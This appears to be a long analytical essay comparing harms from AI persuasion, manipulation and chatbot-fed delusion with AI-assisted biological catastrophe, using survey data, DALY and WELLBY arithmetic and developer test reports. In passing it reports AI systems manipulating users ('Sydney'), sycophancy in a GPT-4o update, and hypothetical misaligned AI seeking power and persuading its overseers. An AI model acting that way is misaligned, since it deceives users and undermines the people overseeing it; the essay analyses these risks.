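Barnes defined "highly competent" persuasion as meaning that someone who knew the AI might be lying would still have about a 50% chance of ending up trusting it over other sources. Barnes gave a 15% chance that such persuasion would become possible at least a year before AI could plan strategically over long periods, and called the estimate "very made-up".

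Barnes judged the threat from persuasion on its own to be perhaps ten times smaller than the threat from standard alignment failure, in which AI systems seek power against their developers' wishes. But Barnes also suggested that about a quarter of such failures would involve persuasion across a whole society. A misaligned system might also persuade the people responsible for it. The eight experts who answered a survey for *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (Levy, Yang and Pelrine, 2026) disagreed about which scenarios of this kind are riskiest.

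### Many moderate harms

An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential to thrive. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls such a risk *decisive* if it involves an abrupt, large-scale event, such as an AI system far more capable than people seizing the world's resources. An *accumulative* risk builds up through smaller disruptions that gradually weaken society until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse.

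Kasirzadeh illustrates accumulative risk with a story set in 2040. Deepfakes and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack on power grids causes blackouts across three continents. Markets collapse, riots break out, and years of disinformation make it harder to restore order. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars. Manipulation doesn't cause the blackouts, but it is part of the reason why the world fails to recover. As premises, the argument is:

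1. AI causes many moderate harms, including manipulation and a loss of trust.
2. These harms make one another worse faster than institutions can repair them.
3. Society becomes so fragile that a shock it would once have survived makes it collapse.
4. It never recovers.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) disputes the claim that harms would occur faster than they could be repaired. He objects that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's team describe only feedback that makes things worse and leave out meaningful opposition. Kasirzadeh does mention people resisting surveillance, but in her account their resistance only leads to more surveillance.

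A toy calculation shows why this disagreement matters. Suppose that each year AI adds 2 units of damage, existing damage causes 10% more, and institutions repair 20% of it. The damage then levels off at 2 ÷ (0.20 − 0.10), or 20 units. If institutions repair only 8%, it grows without limit. Nobody knows either rate for a real society, so the harms could plausibly level off or keep growing.

There is also little evidence that a collapse would be permanent. Past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as COVID-19 showed. The pandemic is good evidence that disruption can spread worldwide, but not that the world couldn't recover.

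Kulveit and colleagues describe how people could lose the ability to command resources or influence outcomes without a sudden shock, possibly while the economy is booming. They call this process *gradual disempowerment*. They argue that economies, cultures and governments serve people fairly well partly because they depend on people's work, taxes and cooperation. If AI takes over those roles, this reason for serving people weakens, even if every AI system does what its users ask.

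Until now, ideas have needed people to spread them, so an ideology that destroyed its followers tended to disappear with them. AI systems that write and circulate ideas could keep such an ideology going even if it had few human followers.

Kulveit and colleagues give the early example of "Sydney", a volatile and sometimes manipulative personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it online, and the posts became part of the training data for later models. A few lines of prompting could then make a Meta model behave similarly. The harm was small, and a chatbot personality is very far from an ideology that can survive without people.

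### Whether societies will adapt

People have coped with the printing press, radio and social media, and they may cope with AI too. Barnes notes that people have long been able to fake photographs without causing much harm, and suspects that most past fears about a decline in public knowledge were wrong. That is a good reason to demand stronger evidence for such fears about AI. Jedlička expects organised opposition and social conflict to change the course of AI long before a slow catastrophe could be complete.

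Kulveit and colleagues reply that defences take time to develop. Society learned slowly and painfully about spam, online radicalisation and social media addiction, and AI may produce new versions of these problems faster than people can learn to recognise them. Earlier technologies also relied on people to create and pass on culture, whereas AI could increasingly do both.

Adapting to AI influence can also do harm. People who avoid being deceived by believing nothing are also hard to warn about an epidemic. Kokotajlo quotes a suggestion that people without trusted filters might ignore arguments altogether and judge speakers by whether they seem friendly. Government protection is risky because a state that can block harmful AI content has more power over what its citizens know.

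A false rumour that a bank is failing can make it fail, because customers rush to withdraw their money. Jedlička argues that the expectation of very powerful AI could similarly cause upheaval before such AI exists. He calls this a *social singularity*. People's ability to adapt makes a permanent catastrophe less likely, but it offers less protection against a crisis that arrives while they are still adapting.

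### Long arguments and thin evidence

An argument with several plausible steps can still be improbable as a whole. If each of four premises has a 70% chance of being true, given that the earlier ones are, the chance that all four are true is 0.7⁴, or about 24%. So people shouldn't be confident in such an argument just because it tells a vivid story, though even a much smaller chance of catastrophe might deserve attention.

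The accumulative argument is especially hard to test. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control as a non-linear process involving many AI systems, with no single agent or event to blame. A company that tests one model before release has little chance of detecting this process.

Kasirzadeh considers the complexity an advantage because it makes the theory more realistic, and she calls for running simulations and monitoring early warning signs. This only partly answers the objection, because when public life seems calm, a supporter of the theory can always say that damage is building up unseen.

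Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring, among other things, AI's share of the economy, the share of popular content that AI creates, and how many people have relationships with AI systems. If all of these rose for many years while voters kept just as much control over their governments, that would count against the theory.

Bengio and colleagues call the general problem an "evidence dilemma". Acting too early can entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society vulnerable. Waiting is especially risky if the harm makes a society worse at noticing and correcting its mistakes.

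### Is there a ceiling to persuasion?

Barnes gives an evolutionary reason to doubt that AI could talk people into anything. People who were easy to manipulate would have been at a disadvantage in the distant past, so there shouldn't be many easy ways for a stranger to take over someone's judgement. The history of attempts to change people's minds fits this. MKUltra, the CIA's Cold War research on mind control, had little success, although Barnes's impression is that the CIA didn't run it very well. Only about 5% of Americans switched their leaning between the two main parties from 2011 to 2017. More recently, AI lost its lead over coached debaters when it had to write at human length and speed.

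But the evolutionary argument applies best to short conversations with people we have no reason to trust. Friends and partners probably have much more influence, and have years to use it. Barnes adds that a persuader only needs to gain someone's trust and bring them back before the effect wears off, rather than win them over permanently in one conversation.

Suppose a daily chat shifts someone's opinion by half a point, and 97% of any shift remains from one day to the next. About 40% would then remain after a month, roughly as in several of the persuasion experiments. If the daily shifts add up, which is still unknown, the total would level off at 0.5 ÷ 0.03, or about 17 points, slightly more than the estimated effect of the most persuasive single conversation.

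A limit on how much one conversation can change someone's views would be weak protection. An assistant that people trust and consult every day might change their views a great deal even if it were no better at persuasion than an ordinary friend. In an epidemic, confusion about whom to believe could lead to deaths even if no AI system had persuaded anyone of anything.

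## Comparing severity with mass-casualty risks

People who call an engineered pandemic more severe than a delusion fed by a chatbot usually mean that it would kill far more people. But "severity" can also refer to how much the survivors suffer, whether they recover, and how likely the harm is. Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) separates some of these meanings. It rates the seriousness of a risk by its *scope* (how many people it threatens), *severity* (how badly it would affect them) and *probability*. Scope runs from one person to all future generations, and severity runs from barely noticeable to "crushing", which means death or a permanent and drastic loss of quality of life.

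On this scheme, Allan Brooks's delusion was personal in scope and well short of crushing, while Adam Raine's death was personal and crushing. Bostrom designed the scheme to pick out threats to humanity's whole future, so it is too coarse for comparing smaller harms. A finer comparison looks like this:

| Dimension | Harm linked to chatbots | An engineered pathogen |
|---|---|---|
| **Deaths** | At least 14 linked to serious cases of delusion by late 2025, with the cause in dispute | None known so far, but possibly millions in one event |
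| **Non-fatal suffering** | Delusions, dependence, suicide attempts, grief | Illness, lasting disability, grief |
| **Number affected** | An unknown share of perhaps a billion users, plus their families | Anyone the pathogen reaches, including people who never used AI |
| **Probability** | Some harm is close to certain, but nobody knows how much | Probably low in any one year, but nobody knows how low |
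| **Reversibility** | Some people recover, though lost relationships may not return | Survivors may recover, but nobody can recall a spreading virus |
| **Speed** | Weeks to years | Days to months |
| **Future generations** | Small, unless the damage to society builds up and becomes permanent | Small, unless humanity dies out or never recovers |

### What people can undo

How reversible a harm is depends on whether someone can stop its cause and whether the existing damage will heal. OpenAI began withdrawing its sycophantic GPT-4o update after three days. Brooks gave up his false belief after about three weeks, although he needed therapy afterwards. A contagious virus is much harder to stop. If each infected person infects three others, a single case leads to about 59,000 new cases in the tenth round of infection, even if the police arrest the culprit on the first day.

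People usually make technology safer by trial and error. A company can release a chatbot, find out what goes wrong and fix it, although some users will be harmed before it does. This method can't work for a disaster that humanity doesn't survive, and it would be a terrible way to learn how to prevent one that kills a million people. So there is a good case for acting on irreversible risks earlier, and on weaker evidence, than on risks that people can correct.

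Irreversible harm isn't limited to biological risks, because a suicide is as irreversible as a death from a virus. Slow harms can also be hard to reverse. Unlike a pandemic, a gradual loss of independent judgement might go unnoticed until few people remembered doing without a chatbot.

### Measures of health and wellbeing

Health economists compare deaths with illness by using the *disability-adjusted life year* (DALY), which is one lost year of full health. Each illness has a weight between 0 (full health) and 1 (as bad as death). The loss from a disease is

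$$\text{DALYs} = \text{years of life lost} + (\text{people ill} \times \text{weight} \times \text{years ill})$$

The death of a 40-year-old who would otherwise have lived to 85 counts as 45 DALYs, while six months in a state with a disability weight of 0.6 counts as 0.3.

DALYs measure health, so they miss much ordinary misery. A man whose marriage ends because he trusted a chatbot's account of his wife may have no diagnosis. The *wellbeing-adjusted life year* (WELLBY) is meant to capture such losses. One WELLBY is one point on a 0-to-10 scale of life satisfaction, for one person, for one year. If the divorce takes the man from 7 to 5 for 18 months, he loses 3 WELLBYs. Deaths are harder to value in WELLBYs, because we must first decide which point on the scale is equivalent to being dead.

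Neither DALYs nor WELLBYs account well for autonomy. Suppose a woman lets a chatbot decide whom she sees and what she believes about them. She sleeps well and rates her life at 8, up from 7. She incurs no DALYs and gains one WELLBY a year, even if most of what she now believes about her friends is false. Someone in a manic delusion might report a 10. Similarly, Claude users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations in which Claude risked taking over their judgement.

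Asking people again after they recover would catch some of this, since they may see the episode very differently by then, but it would miss anyone who never recovers. It would be more honest to count people with seriously impaired judgement separately, recording how many there are and how long the impairment lasts, and to admit that there is no agreed rate for converting those figures into an equivalent number of deaths.

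### A worked comparison

The calculation below is an illustration, not an estimate of how many people chatbots kill. About 727,000 people died by suicide in 2021, according to WHO's *Suicide worldwide in 2021*, a set of estimates from the World Health Organization. Suppose that ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users in a world of 8.2 billion people, and that the users die by suicide at the average rate. The number of suicides among them each year is then

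$$727{,}000 \times \frac{1.2}{8.2} \approx 106{,}000$$

Most of these people would have died even without ChatGPT. If 1% would not have, the attributable fraction is 1%, which gives about 1,060 deaths a year. An event that kills a million people, with a 0.1% chance of happening each year, causes about the same number of annual deaths on average. So does an event that kills ten million, with a 0.01% chance each year.

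The comparison has to use only the probability of catastrophe that AI adds. If terrorists' annual chance of killing a million people is 0.2% without AI and 0.3% with it, AI accounts for only 0.1 percentage points.

The user count is 50% higher than the 800 million reported for 2025, and using the older figure would reduce 106,000 to about 71,000. The world average suicide rate is probably too low for ChatGPT's users, because it includes young children and because ChatGPT may have more than its share of users in high-income countries, where the rate is well above average. WHO counts 73% of suicides in low- and middle-income countries, which leaves 27% for high-income countries, with roughly a sixth of the world's people. Corrections like these might change the total by a factor of two.

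The estimated share of suicides attributable to ChatGPT could easily be wrong by a factor of a hundred. If ChatGPT users die by suicide at the average rate, about 2,000 do so every week, and 1% of those deaths would be 20 a week. News reports up to late 2025 had linked only about 14 deaths to serious delusions. If 1% is right, journalists and lawyers have missed nearly all the cases, which is possible because many relatives may never read the chats.

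| Attributable fraction | Deaths a year | Matching annual probability of an event that kills one million | Matching annual probability of an event that kills ten million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5,300 | 0.53% | 0.053% |
| 1% | 1,060 | 0.11% | 0.011% |
| 0.1% | 106 | 0.011% | 0.0011% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −1% | 1,060 fewer | None | None |

The fraction is negative if chatbots prevent more suicides than they cause. If ChatGPT caused 1,060 suicides a year and prevented 1,600, it would save a net 540 lives. The fraction would be about −0.5%, and there would be no net harm to compare with a pandemic.

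But 1,060 people would still have died unnecessarily. The net figure matters for deciding whether people should have chatbots at all, but the number of deaths caused matters more for deciding how much effort to spend on making chatbots safer, provided that developers can remove the harmful behaviour without losing the helpful kind. The same applies to biology, where a preventable attack is just as worth preventing even though AI also helps researchers develop drugs.

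#### Adding non-fatal harm

For each adult who dies by suicide, more than 20 others may attempt it, according to WHO's *Mental Health, Brain Health and Substance Use*. At 20 attempts per death, the 1,060 deaths would imply about 21,000 attempts. The next table converts these harms into DALYs using invented but not unreasonable numbers. It assumes that each death takes away 40 years of life, which is plausible because 56% of suicides happen before age 50. It also assumes that chatbots leave one user in a thousand mildly depressed for a year.

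| Harm | Calculation | DALYs a year |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1,060 × 40 years | 42,400 |
| Suicide attempts | 21,200 × 0.2 | 4,240 |
| Mild depression | 1,200,000 × 0.15 × 1 year | 180,000 |

The total is about 227,000 DALYs, more than five times the loss from the deaths alone. If an attack that killed a million people also took 40 years of life from each victim, it would need an annual probability of about 0.57% to match this total, instead of 0.1%. This comparison slightly understates the harm from the attack, because a pandemic would also leave many survivors ill or bereaved.

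Mild depression accounts for the largest share of the harm here, although it is the least dramatic of the three harms. Its share is even larger in WELLBYs. If each depressed person loses two points of life satisfaction for a year, the loss is 2.4 million WELLBYs. The deaths account for about 297,000, assuming that the people who died would otherwise have averaged 7 and that 0 is the point where life is no better than death. People who think that no number of mild losses can outweigh a death will reject this comparison. For everyone else, the result depends on the assumed figure of one user in a thousand, which could be far too high.

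#### Equal averages, different risks

Two risks with the same average number of deaths can still look very different. Over ten years, the chatbot in this example would cause about 10,600 deaths. The attack would have a 99% chance of killing nobody and a 1% chance of killing a million.

A million deaths in a few months could overwhelm hospitals and food supplies, which is a reason to fear the attack more. That is grounds for raising the estimated death toll, not for counting each death as worse. Some people would give up more to avoid the worst outcome even if the average death tolls were equal, much as they buy insurance. Others think each death matters equally to the person who dies, however many others die that year.

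### When extinction enters the sum

The comparison changes if a catastrophe could end humanity. The philosopher Derek Parfit, whom Bostrom quotes, compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and one that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because only the second war would prevent the rest of human history. He believed most people think the opposite.

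Bostrom puts numbers on this. If the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can support a billion people at a time, about $10^{16}$ people could still live full lives. Reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would then be worth

$$10^{16} \times 10^{-8} = 10^{8} \text{ lives}$$

or 100 million. On this reckoning, the 1,060 deaths a year in the illustration would match an annual extinction probability of about one in ten trillion. Anyone who gives AI a higher chance than that of causing extinction would have to rank extinction first.

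Bostrom says his calculation assumes that lives usually have positive value, that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one, and that it makes no difference whether a person already exists or might be born in a million years.

Many people reject the last assumption. On their view, extinction is terrible for those who die, but nobody is wronged by never being born. This lowers the stakes from $10^{16}$ lives to about 8.2 billion, and the annual probability that matches 1,060 deaths rises to about one in eight million. Someone who thinks AI adds even a one-in-a-million chance of extinction each year should expect about 8,200 deaths a year from it on average, so extinction risk can outweigh those 1,060 deaths even if future people don't count.

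Another objection is that the reasoning leads to implausible conclusions. Bostrom notes that one might value even the tiniest reduction in existential risk above saving a billion lives for certain. Philosophers call such conclusions *fanatical*, and some take them as a sign that multiplying huge values by minuscule probabilities is a mistake. One alternative is to ignore any probability below some cutoff, but this is hard to do consistently. A yearly risk of one in a million is a daily risk of about one in 365 million, so whether a risk falls below the cutoff depends on the period considered.

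It is also doubtful that anyone can estimate such probabilities. Nobody has evidence that could distinguish a risk of one in ten trillion from one a thousand times larger, or from zero. Bostrom replies that doubt about an estimate often makes the risk larger. Suppose an analysis puts the chance of some disaster at one in a billion, but there is a 1% chance that the analysis is badly wrong and the true figure is one in 10,000. The overall chance is then about one in a million, a thousand times higher than the analysis suggested. This argument works well against confident claims that a disaster is impossible, but it doesn't help decide which of two poorly understood disasters to prioritize.

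The argument from extinction doesn't automatically favour work on biological attacks over work against manipulation. Bostrom points out that saving a billion lives would almost certainly affect existential risk indirectly, for better or worse, and that this effect would matter more than the lives themselves. Work against manipulation could also have such effects, if a society that can't agree on facts is more likely to collapse permanently. And most attacks that safety teams plan against would not cause extinction. The world wars and the Spanish flu barely show on a graph of world population over the last century. An attack that killed ten million people would be horrific, but the multiplier of $10^{16}$ would apply only to its chance of leading to a permanent catastrophe.

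Bostrom presents prioritizing existential risk as a rule of thumb for people who want to benefit humanity as a whole, and says that other moral ends exist. A company also has duties to the people who use its product. The existence of worse risks doesn't reduce those duties, just as a doctor owes a patient the same care even though a pandemic would be worse.

### The evidence on each side

Researchers can observe delusions and suicides among chatbot users, but they can't easily tell whether the chatbot was responsible. They can also measure what a model can do in biology, but no biological catastrophe caused with AI has happened yet. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* reports no public evidence that an AI agent has started a biological weapons project, bought materials for one or released a pathogen on its own initiative.

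The lack of a catastrophe so far is weak evidence that the risk is small. ChatGPT came out in late 2022. If the annual chance of a million-death attack with AI help were 0.1%, four years without one would be more than 99% likely. Even if the annual chance were 10%, the likelihood would be about 66%. People therefore have to judge the risk from indirect evidence, mostly tests of how much AI helps with parts of the work an attack requires.

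The trial by Hong and colleagues, the largest public experiment of this kind in a real laboratory, found no significant difference in the share of novices who completed the core tasks with mid-2025 models and with only the internet. The researchers had planned for success rates of 40.4% with models and 18.8% without, but only about 6% of participants succeeded. The trial therefore had a 36% chance of detecting even a doubling of the odds of success.

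The models did help with some of the work. In the group with models, 68.8% succeeded in growing human cells, compared with 55.3% of the others, and they did so about six days sooner. The group with models was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. But the trial was easier than a real project. Participants were given a laboratory and materials, some tasks were simplified, and no one had to combine the steps into one continuous process.

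A common reading of the result is that laboratory work requires *tacit knowledge*, the know-how that people get from practice and can't learn from text. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a reanalysis by the biosecurity group SecureBio and RAND, found that bad advice was also to blame. In one task, participants had to choose the right DNA fragments from a set and then join them. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right fragments, but only 12 of them finished the task, which suggests that the others had trouble with the physical work.

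But many of the 56 had requested several fragments and then used the wrong ones. According to their notebooks, only 29 used both the right fragments and a method that could work. Twelve successes out of 29 is 41%, about twice the rate from the original count. The true rate for novices with good advice could be lower, since the 29 may have been more able than the rest. Still, better models can fix wrong advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes.

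Other SecureBio scientists doubt that inexperience was ever much protection. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested novices on computer-based biology tasks in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, and found that those with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. Novices with models also beat experts without them on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so people may get more out of the same models with practice.

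The results of the computer tests and the laboratory trial are compatible, because a model can be excellent at answering questions about viruses but of limited use to someone whose cell cultures are dying for reasons they can't describe.

#### What developers concluded in 2026

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the rare experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop a *new* weapon of that kind.

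Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, the test report published with the model in September, treats the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. Anthropic says it is hard to be fully confident about CB-1, so the company assumes the worse case. The model scored 0.58 on a practical virology test, on which experts average 0.221. Biology experts gave its uplift a median rating of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, meaning that it saves an expert meaningful time. Of three chemistry experts, two rated it about as useful as a knowledgeable specialist and one gave it 0. With so few experts and such disagreement, the ratings are only a rough guide.

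The model also made errors of scale and guessed at quantities. Users who didn't know enough to challenge it tended to carry its mistakes forward, so these mistakes should hinder novices most. Anthropic considers the catastrophic risk from known weapons, with safeguards in place, "low, but still not negligible", which can't be used in the sum above because it isn't a number. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, reaches the same conclusion about both thresholds.

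Anthropic also placed its next model, Mythos 5.2, below CB-2. In an exercise with teams of experts, no plan to date had scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, according to the test report quoted in thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. But the graders estimated that the plans would have taken 15 working days to produce without the model, compared with 8.4 for those made with Opus 5.5. thezvi agrees with Anthropic's decision, but complains that such judgements come down to "vibes" and that nobody knows what score would have changed it.

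These tests, like the trial with novices, mostly measure what the model can do without its safeguards. The public version blocks most biology research tasks and passes them to an older model, though organisations can apply for fuller access, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). An attacker would have to get around those safeguards or use a model that anyone can download and run privately.

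#### Suspicious use in the real world

Some people have tried to get around the safeguards. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*, 2026). In one of the five cases, researchers planned to introduce mutations into a dangerous bird flu virus to make it spread more easily among mammals, according to *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase*, Digi24's Romanian account of reporting by the Guardian. Legitimate laboratories do similar experiments to prepare for pandemics, so the request alone doesn't prove that anyone wanted a weapon.

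These users were trained scientists. Filippa Lentzos of King's College London told the Guardian that AI in such cases amplifies existing expertise. Experts quoted in Lianhe Zaobao's *AI让生物武器更易研发*, which draws on Australia's ABC, say that AI doesn't yet let ordinary people make biological weapons easily, because the work still takes skill and equipment worth tens of thousands of dollars. If they are right, experiments on novices may miss the people who would gain the most from AI.

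Digi24 also describes a case in India, where police suspected a doctor and others of planning to make the poison ricin with kitchen equipment. The suspects had allegedly used chatbots and AI search tools to find out how. It isn't clear whether these tools helped them more than an ordinary search engine would have.

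## Why physical catastrophe attracts more attention

In surveys, most groups don't rank AI-assisted weapons as their top worry about AI, even though a plot to make ricin or a more contagious bird flu is frightening. Those who clearly do are a fairly small set of people who work in frontier safety or fund it, so a universal fear of plagues can't fully explain why physical catastrophe attracts more attention.

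### Who puts catastrophe first

Many Americans are pessimistic about AI, but apparently not mainly because of weapons. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults, in which 40% expected AI to be bad for society over the next 20 years and 31% expected it to be bad for them personally. The Verge Today's *Pew research americans want ai out of their personal lives* reports that the top concern in Pew's 2025 survey was AI's effect on human abilities and connections, followed by misinformation.

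Many people take extinction from AI seriously when pollsters ask about it. *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (SmarterArticles, 2026) reports that 53% of 1,770 US adults told YouGov in October 2025 that AI was at least somewhat likely to destroy humanity. *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reports that a majority also saw such a risk in a September 2026 poll. Neither result shows how people would rank extinction against other harms.

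Few people think that chatbots have hurt them. In the survey by Gottfried and colleagues, 5% of adults said chatbots hurt their happiness and 7% said they hurt their relationships. Only 49% of adults use chatbots, so that is roughly 10% and 14% of users. About as many people said that chatbots helped. Self-reports probably miss some of the harm, as users' ratings of their conversations do.

More AI researchers worry about false information than about engineered viruses. The research group AI Impacts surveyed 1,580 of them in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, 83% felt substantial or extreme concern about AI making false information easier to spread in the next 30 years, and 77% about large-scale manipulation of public opinion. About 70% were as concerned about dangerous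 groups getting powerful tools such as engineered viruses, and 46% about a powerful AI with badly set goals.

Yet about half of these researchers gave at least a 10% chance to human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Their "concern" apparently reflected both how bad an outcome would be and how likely it seemed, and false information is already here. Only 10% of the researchers AI Impacts invited replied. Researchers at frontier companies, whose ranking most needs explaining, were probably underrepresented because their employers now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts drew its list.

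In another survey, AI researchers answered an open question about what worried them most. Only 3% named existential risk, while 9% named misinformation, according to Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* But 11% named malicious use, which can include weapons, so the answers don't show whether researchers worry more about physical catastrophe or influence-based harms.

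In the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026*, leaders and experts ranked misinformation and disinformation second among global risks over the next two years and fourth over the next ten. Biological weapons don't appear in either top ten. "Adverse outcomes of AI technologies" ranked 30th over two years and 5th over ten, but the category is too broad to show which outcomes people had in mind. Much misinformation also has nothing to do with AI.

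*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a direct comparison. It reports a *Delphi study*, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and read one another's reasons in between. When 272 AI experts each chose the three risks that concerned them most, weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, compared with 22.1% for disinformation and influence and 21.6% for the loss of a shared reality.

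The experts' average severity ratings were also close, at 3.49 for weapons and cyberattacks and 3.44 for false information on a scale from 1 to 5. But the experts gave weapons and cyberattacks a 21.0% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, compared with 12.8% for false information. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or an equally large intangible harm, such as a global collapse of democracy.

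Overreliance on AI and its unsafe use came 8th of the 24 risks in these experts' level of concern but only 20th in their severity estimates. Saeri and colleagues suggest two possible reasons for the gap. The severity scale may have missed something the experts cared about, or the risk may have come to mind easily for people who don't specialise in it.

The claim that people treat psychological and influence-based harms as less urgent is therefore false for the public and doubtful for AI researchers in general. It fits frontier safety teams much better. OpenAI's 2025 framework, for example, leaves out persuasion. The claim also fits some of the field's funders. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), a large funder, places its AI work in a portfolio on global catastrophic risks, next to biosecurity.

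### Dread and unfamiliarity

The best-known research on why some risks frighten people more than others is Paul Slovic's. *Perception of Risk*, his 1987 article in *Science*, describes studies in which people rated dozens of hazards on qualities such as how new they were and how many people they could kill at once. Many of these ratings were correlated, and two clusters, which Slovic called *dread risk* and *unknown risk*, accounted for most of the pattern. These categories also apply roughly to AI.

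| Quality | Cluster | Engineered pathogen | Harm from chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Could kill many people at once** | Dread | Yes | No |
| **People can't control their exposure** | Dread | Yes | Partly, since users can close the app |
| **The people at risk get none of the benefit** | Dread | Mostly | No, since users get help and company |
| **New and poorly understood** | Unknown | Yes | Yes |
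| **The harm is delayed or hard to see** | Unknown | For days or weeks | For months or years |

Chatbots are about as unfamiliar as pathogens but arouse much less dread. Dread was by far more strongly correlated than unfamiliarity with how risky laypeople judged a hazard to be and how strictly they wanted the government to regulate it. Experts' judgements matched annual deaths more closely than laypeople's did. For example, students and members of the League of Women Voters ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while experts ranked it 20th.

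Dread is partly reasonable. Slovic thought that laypeople had legitimate concerns that experts' death counts left out. Two of the qualities that arouse dread, lack of control and the potential for mass death, are good reasons to take precautions. Horror at a particular way of dying is a much worse reason, because it doesn't make the death matter more.

Dread probably explains newspaper headlines better than it explains safety frameworks. It should affect laypeople at least as much as experts, but laypeople worry about misinformation and AI's effect on human connections, while safety teams worry about pathogens.

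### Vivid events and slow losses

People tend to judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, a habit that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman named the *availability heuristic* in 1973. In 1978, Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues asked Americans how often people died of various causes. Participants thought accidents killed about as many people as diseases, which actually killed about 15 times as many.

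Availability is a bias, since a memorable example is little evidence of how often something happens. But it doesn't clearly draw more attention to pathogens than to chatbots. COVID-19 and disaster films make an AI-assisted pandemic easy to picture, but nobody can remember one, whereas the cases of Adam Raine and Allan Brooks have been in the news for more than a year.

The bias is easier to see among influence-based harms. *The Mitigation Paradox* (Loth and Pahl, 2026) surveyed 54 experts on AI disinformation, and 78% rated election-related video deepfakes as the most urgent risk. Text may well be the bigger problem. *A Policy Playbook to Inoculate the Public Against AI Text Falsehoods* (Valenzuela and Herasimenka, 2026) describes a review of 24 randomised trials with more than 33,000 participants, which concluded that the most immediate and persuasive risk from generative AI is textual,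 partly because people have learned to distrust AI images. But a fake video, such as the one of missiles falling on Tel Aviv that fooled a former French ambassador, makes a better news story than misleading text.

Slow losses are also easy to overlook. In *What's the harm?*, the fact-checking charity Full Fact analysed 112 AI-made or AI-altered fakes that circulated in the UK between January 2025 and March 2026, and judged that 46 could cause specific real-world harm. Most of the possible consequences were gradual effects on people's attitudes, and few were direct triggers of action. A newsroom or regulator that reacts only to direct triggers would have little reason to respond to most of these fakes.

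People also get used to gradual change. In a 2019 paper, Frances Moore and colleagues used more than two billion tweets to study how people talk about the weather. They found that unusual temperatures stopped seeming remarkable after a few years, because people compared them only with recent weather. Nobody has shown that the same happens with reliance on chatbots, but it easily could. A teenager who has always asked a chatbot how to answer her friends can't remember a time when she did it without one.

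Slow harms can potentially be corrected as they develop, which is a reasonable argument for putting sudden ones first. But correcting a slow harm depends on someone measuring it, so the argument supports monitoring chatbots more than ignoring them.

Scattered victims attract less attention than victims of a single event. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer estimated that this caused about 1,500 extra road deaths over the following year. Each looked like an ordinary road death. Any suicides that chatbots cause would be similarly hard to notice. They would happen in separate families, often to people with other problems, and only statistics could reveal how many extra deaths there were. A single large event can do extra damage, which justifies some of the difference in attention, but the rest is hard to defend.

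### The discount on mental injury

Some people may rank psychological harm lower because they think it is less serious than physical injury, though the evidence for this is mixed. Researchers based the disability weights used in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs) on surveys in which tens of thousands of people compared descriptions of ill health. A higher weight means worse health, and severe depression got 0.658, compared with 0.443 for losing both legs without treatment. People who read a plain description of severe depression evidently recognise how bad it is.

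People seem less willing to pay to prevent psychological harm than physical harm. In a 2012 study by Dylan Smith and colleagues, Americans rated depression and schizophrenia as more of a burden than conditions such as partial blindness, but they were willing to pay less, relative to that burden, to avoid them. This looks like a bias, because the same people made both judgments. US insurers also used to cover mental illness much less generously than physical illness, and Congress passed laws in 1996 and 2008 to narrow the gap.

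#### Limits in tort law

Tort law, which decides when people can sue for injuries, discounts psychological harm more openly. US courts long rejected most claims for negligently caused emotional distress unless something had physically struck the claimant. Most states have relaxed this rule, but the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of US law, still imposes liability for negligently caused emotional harm mainly when the defendant put the claimant in immediate danger of bodily harm, or when the harm arose from an activity or relationship in which carelessness is especially likely to cause serious distress.

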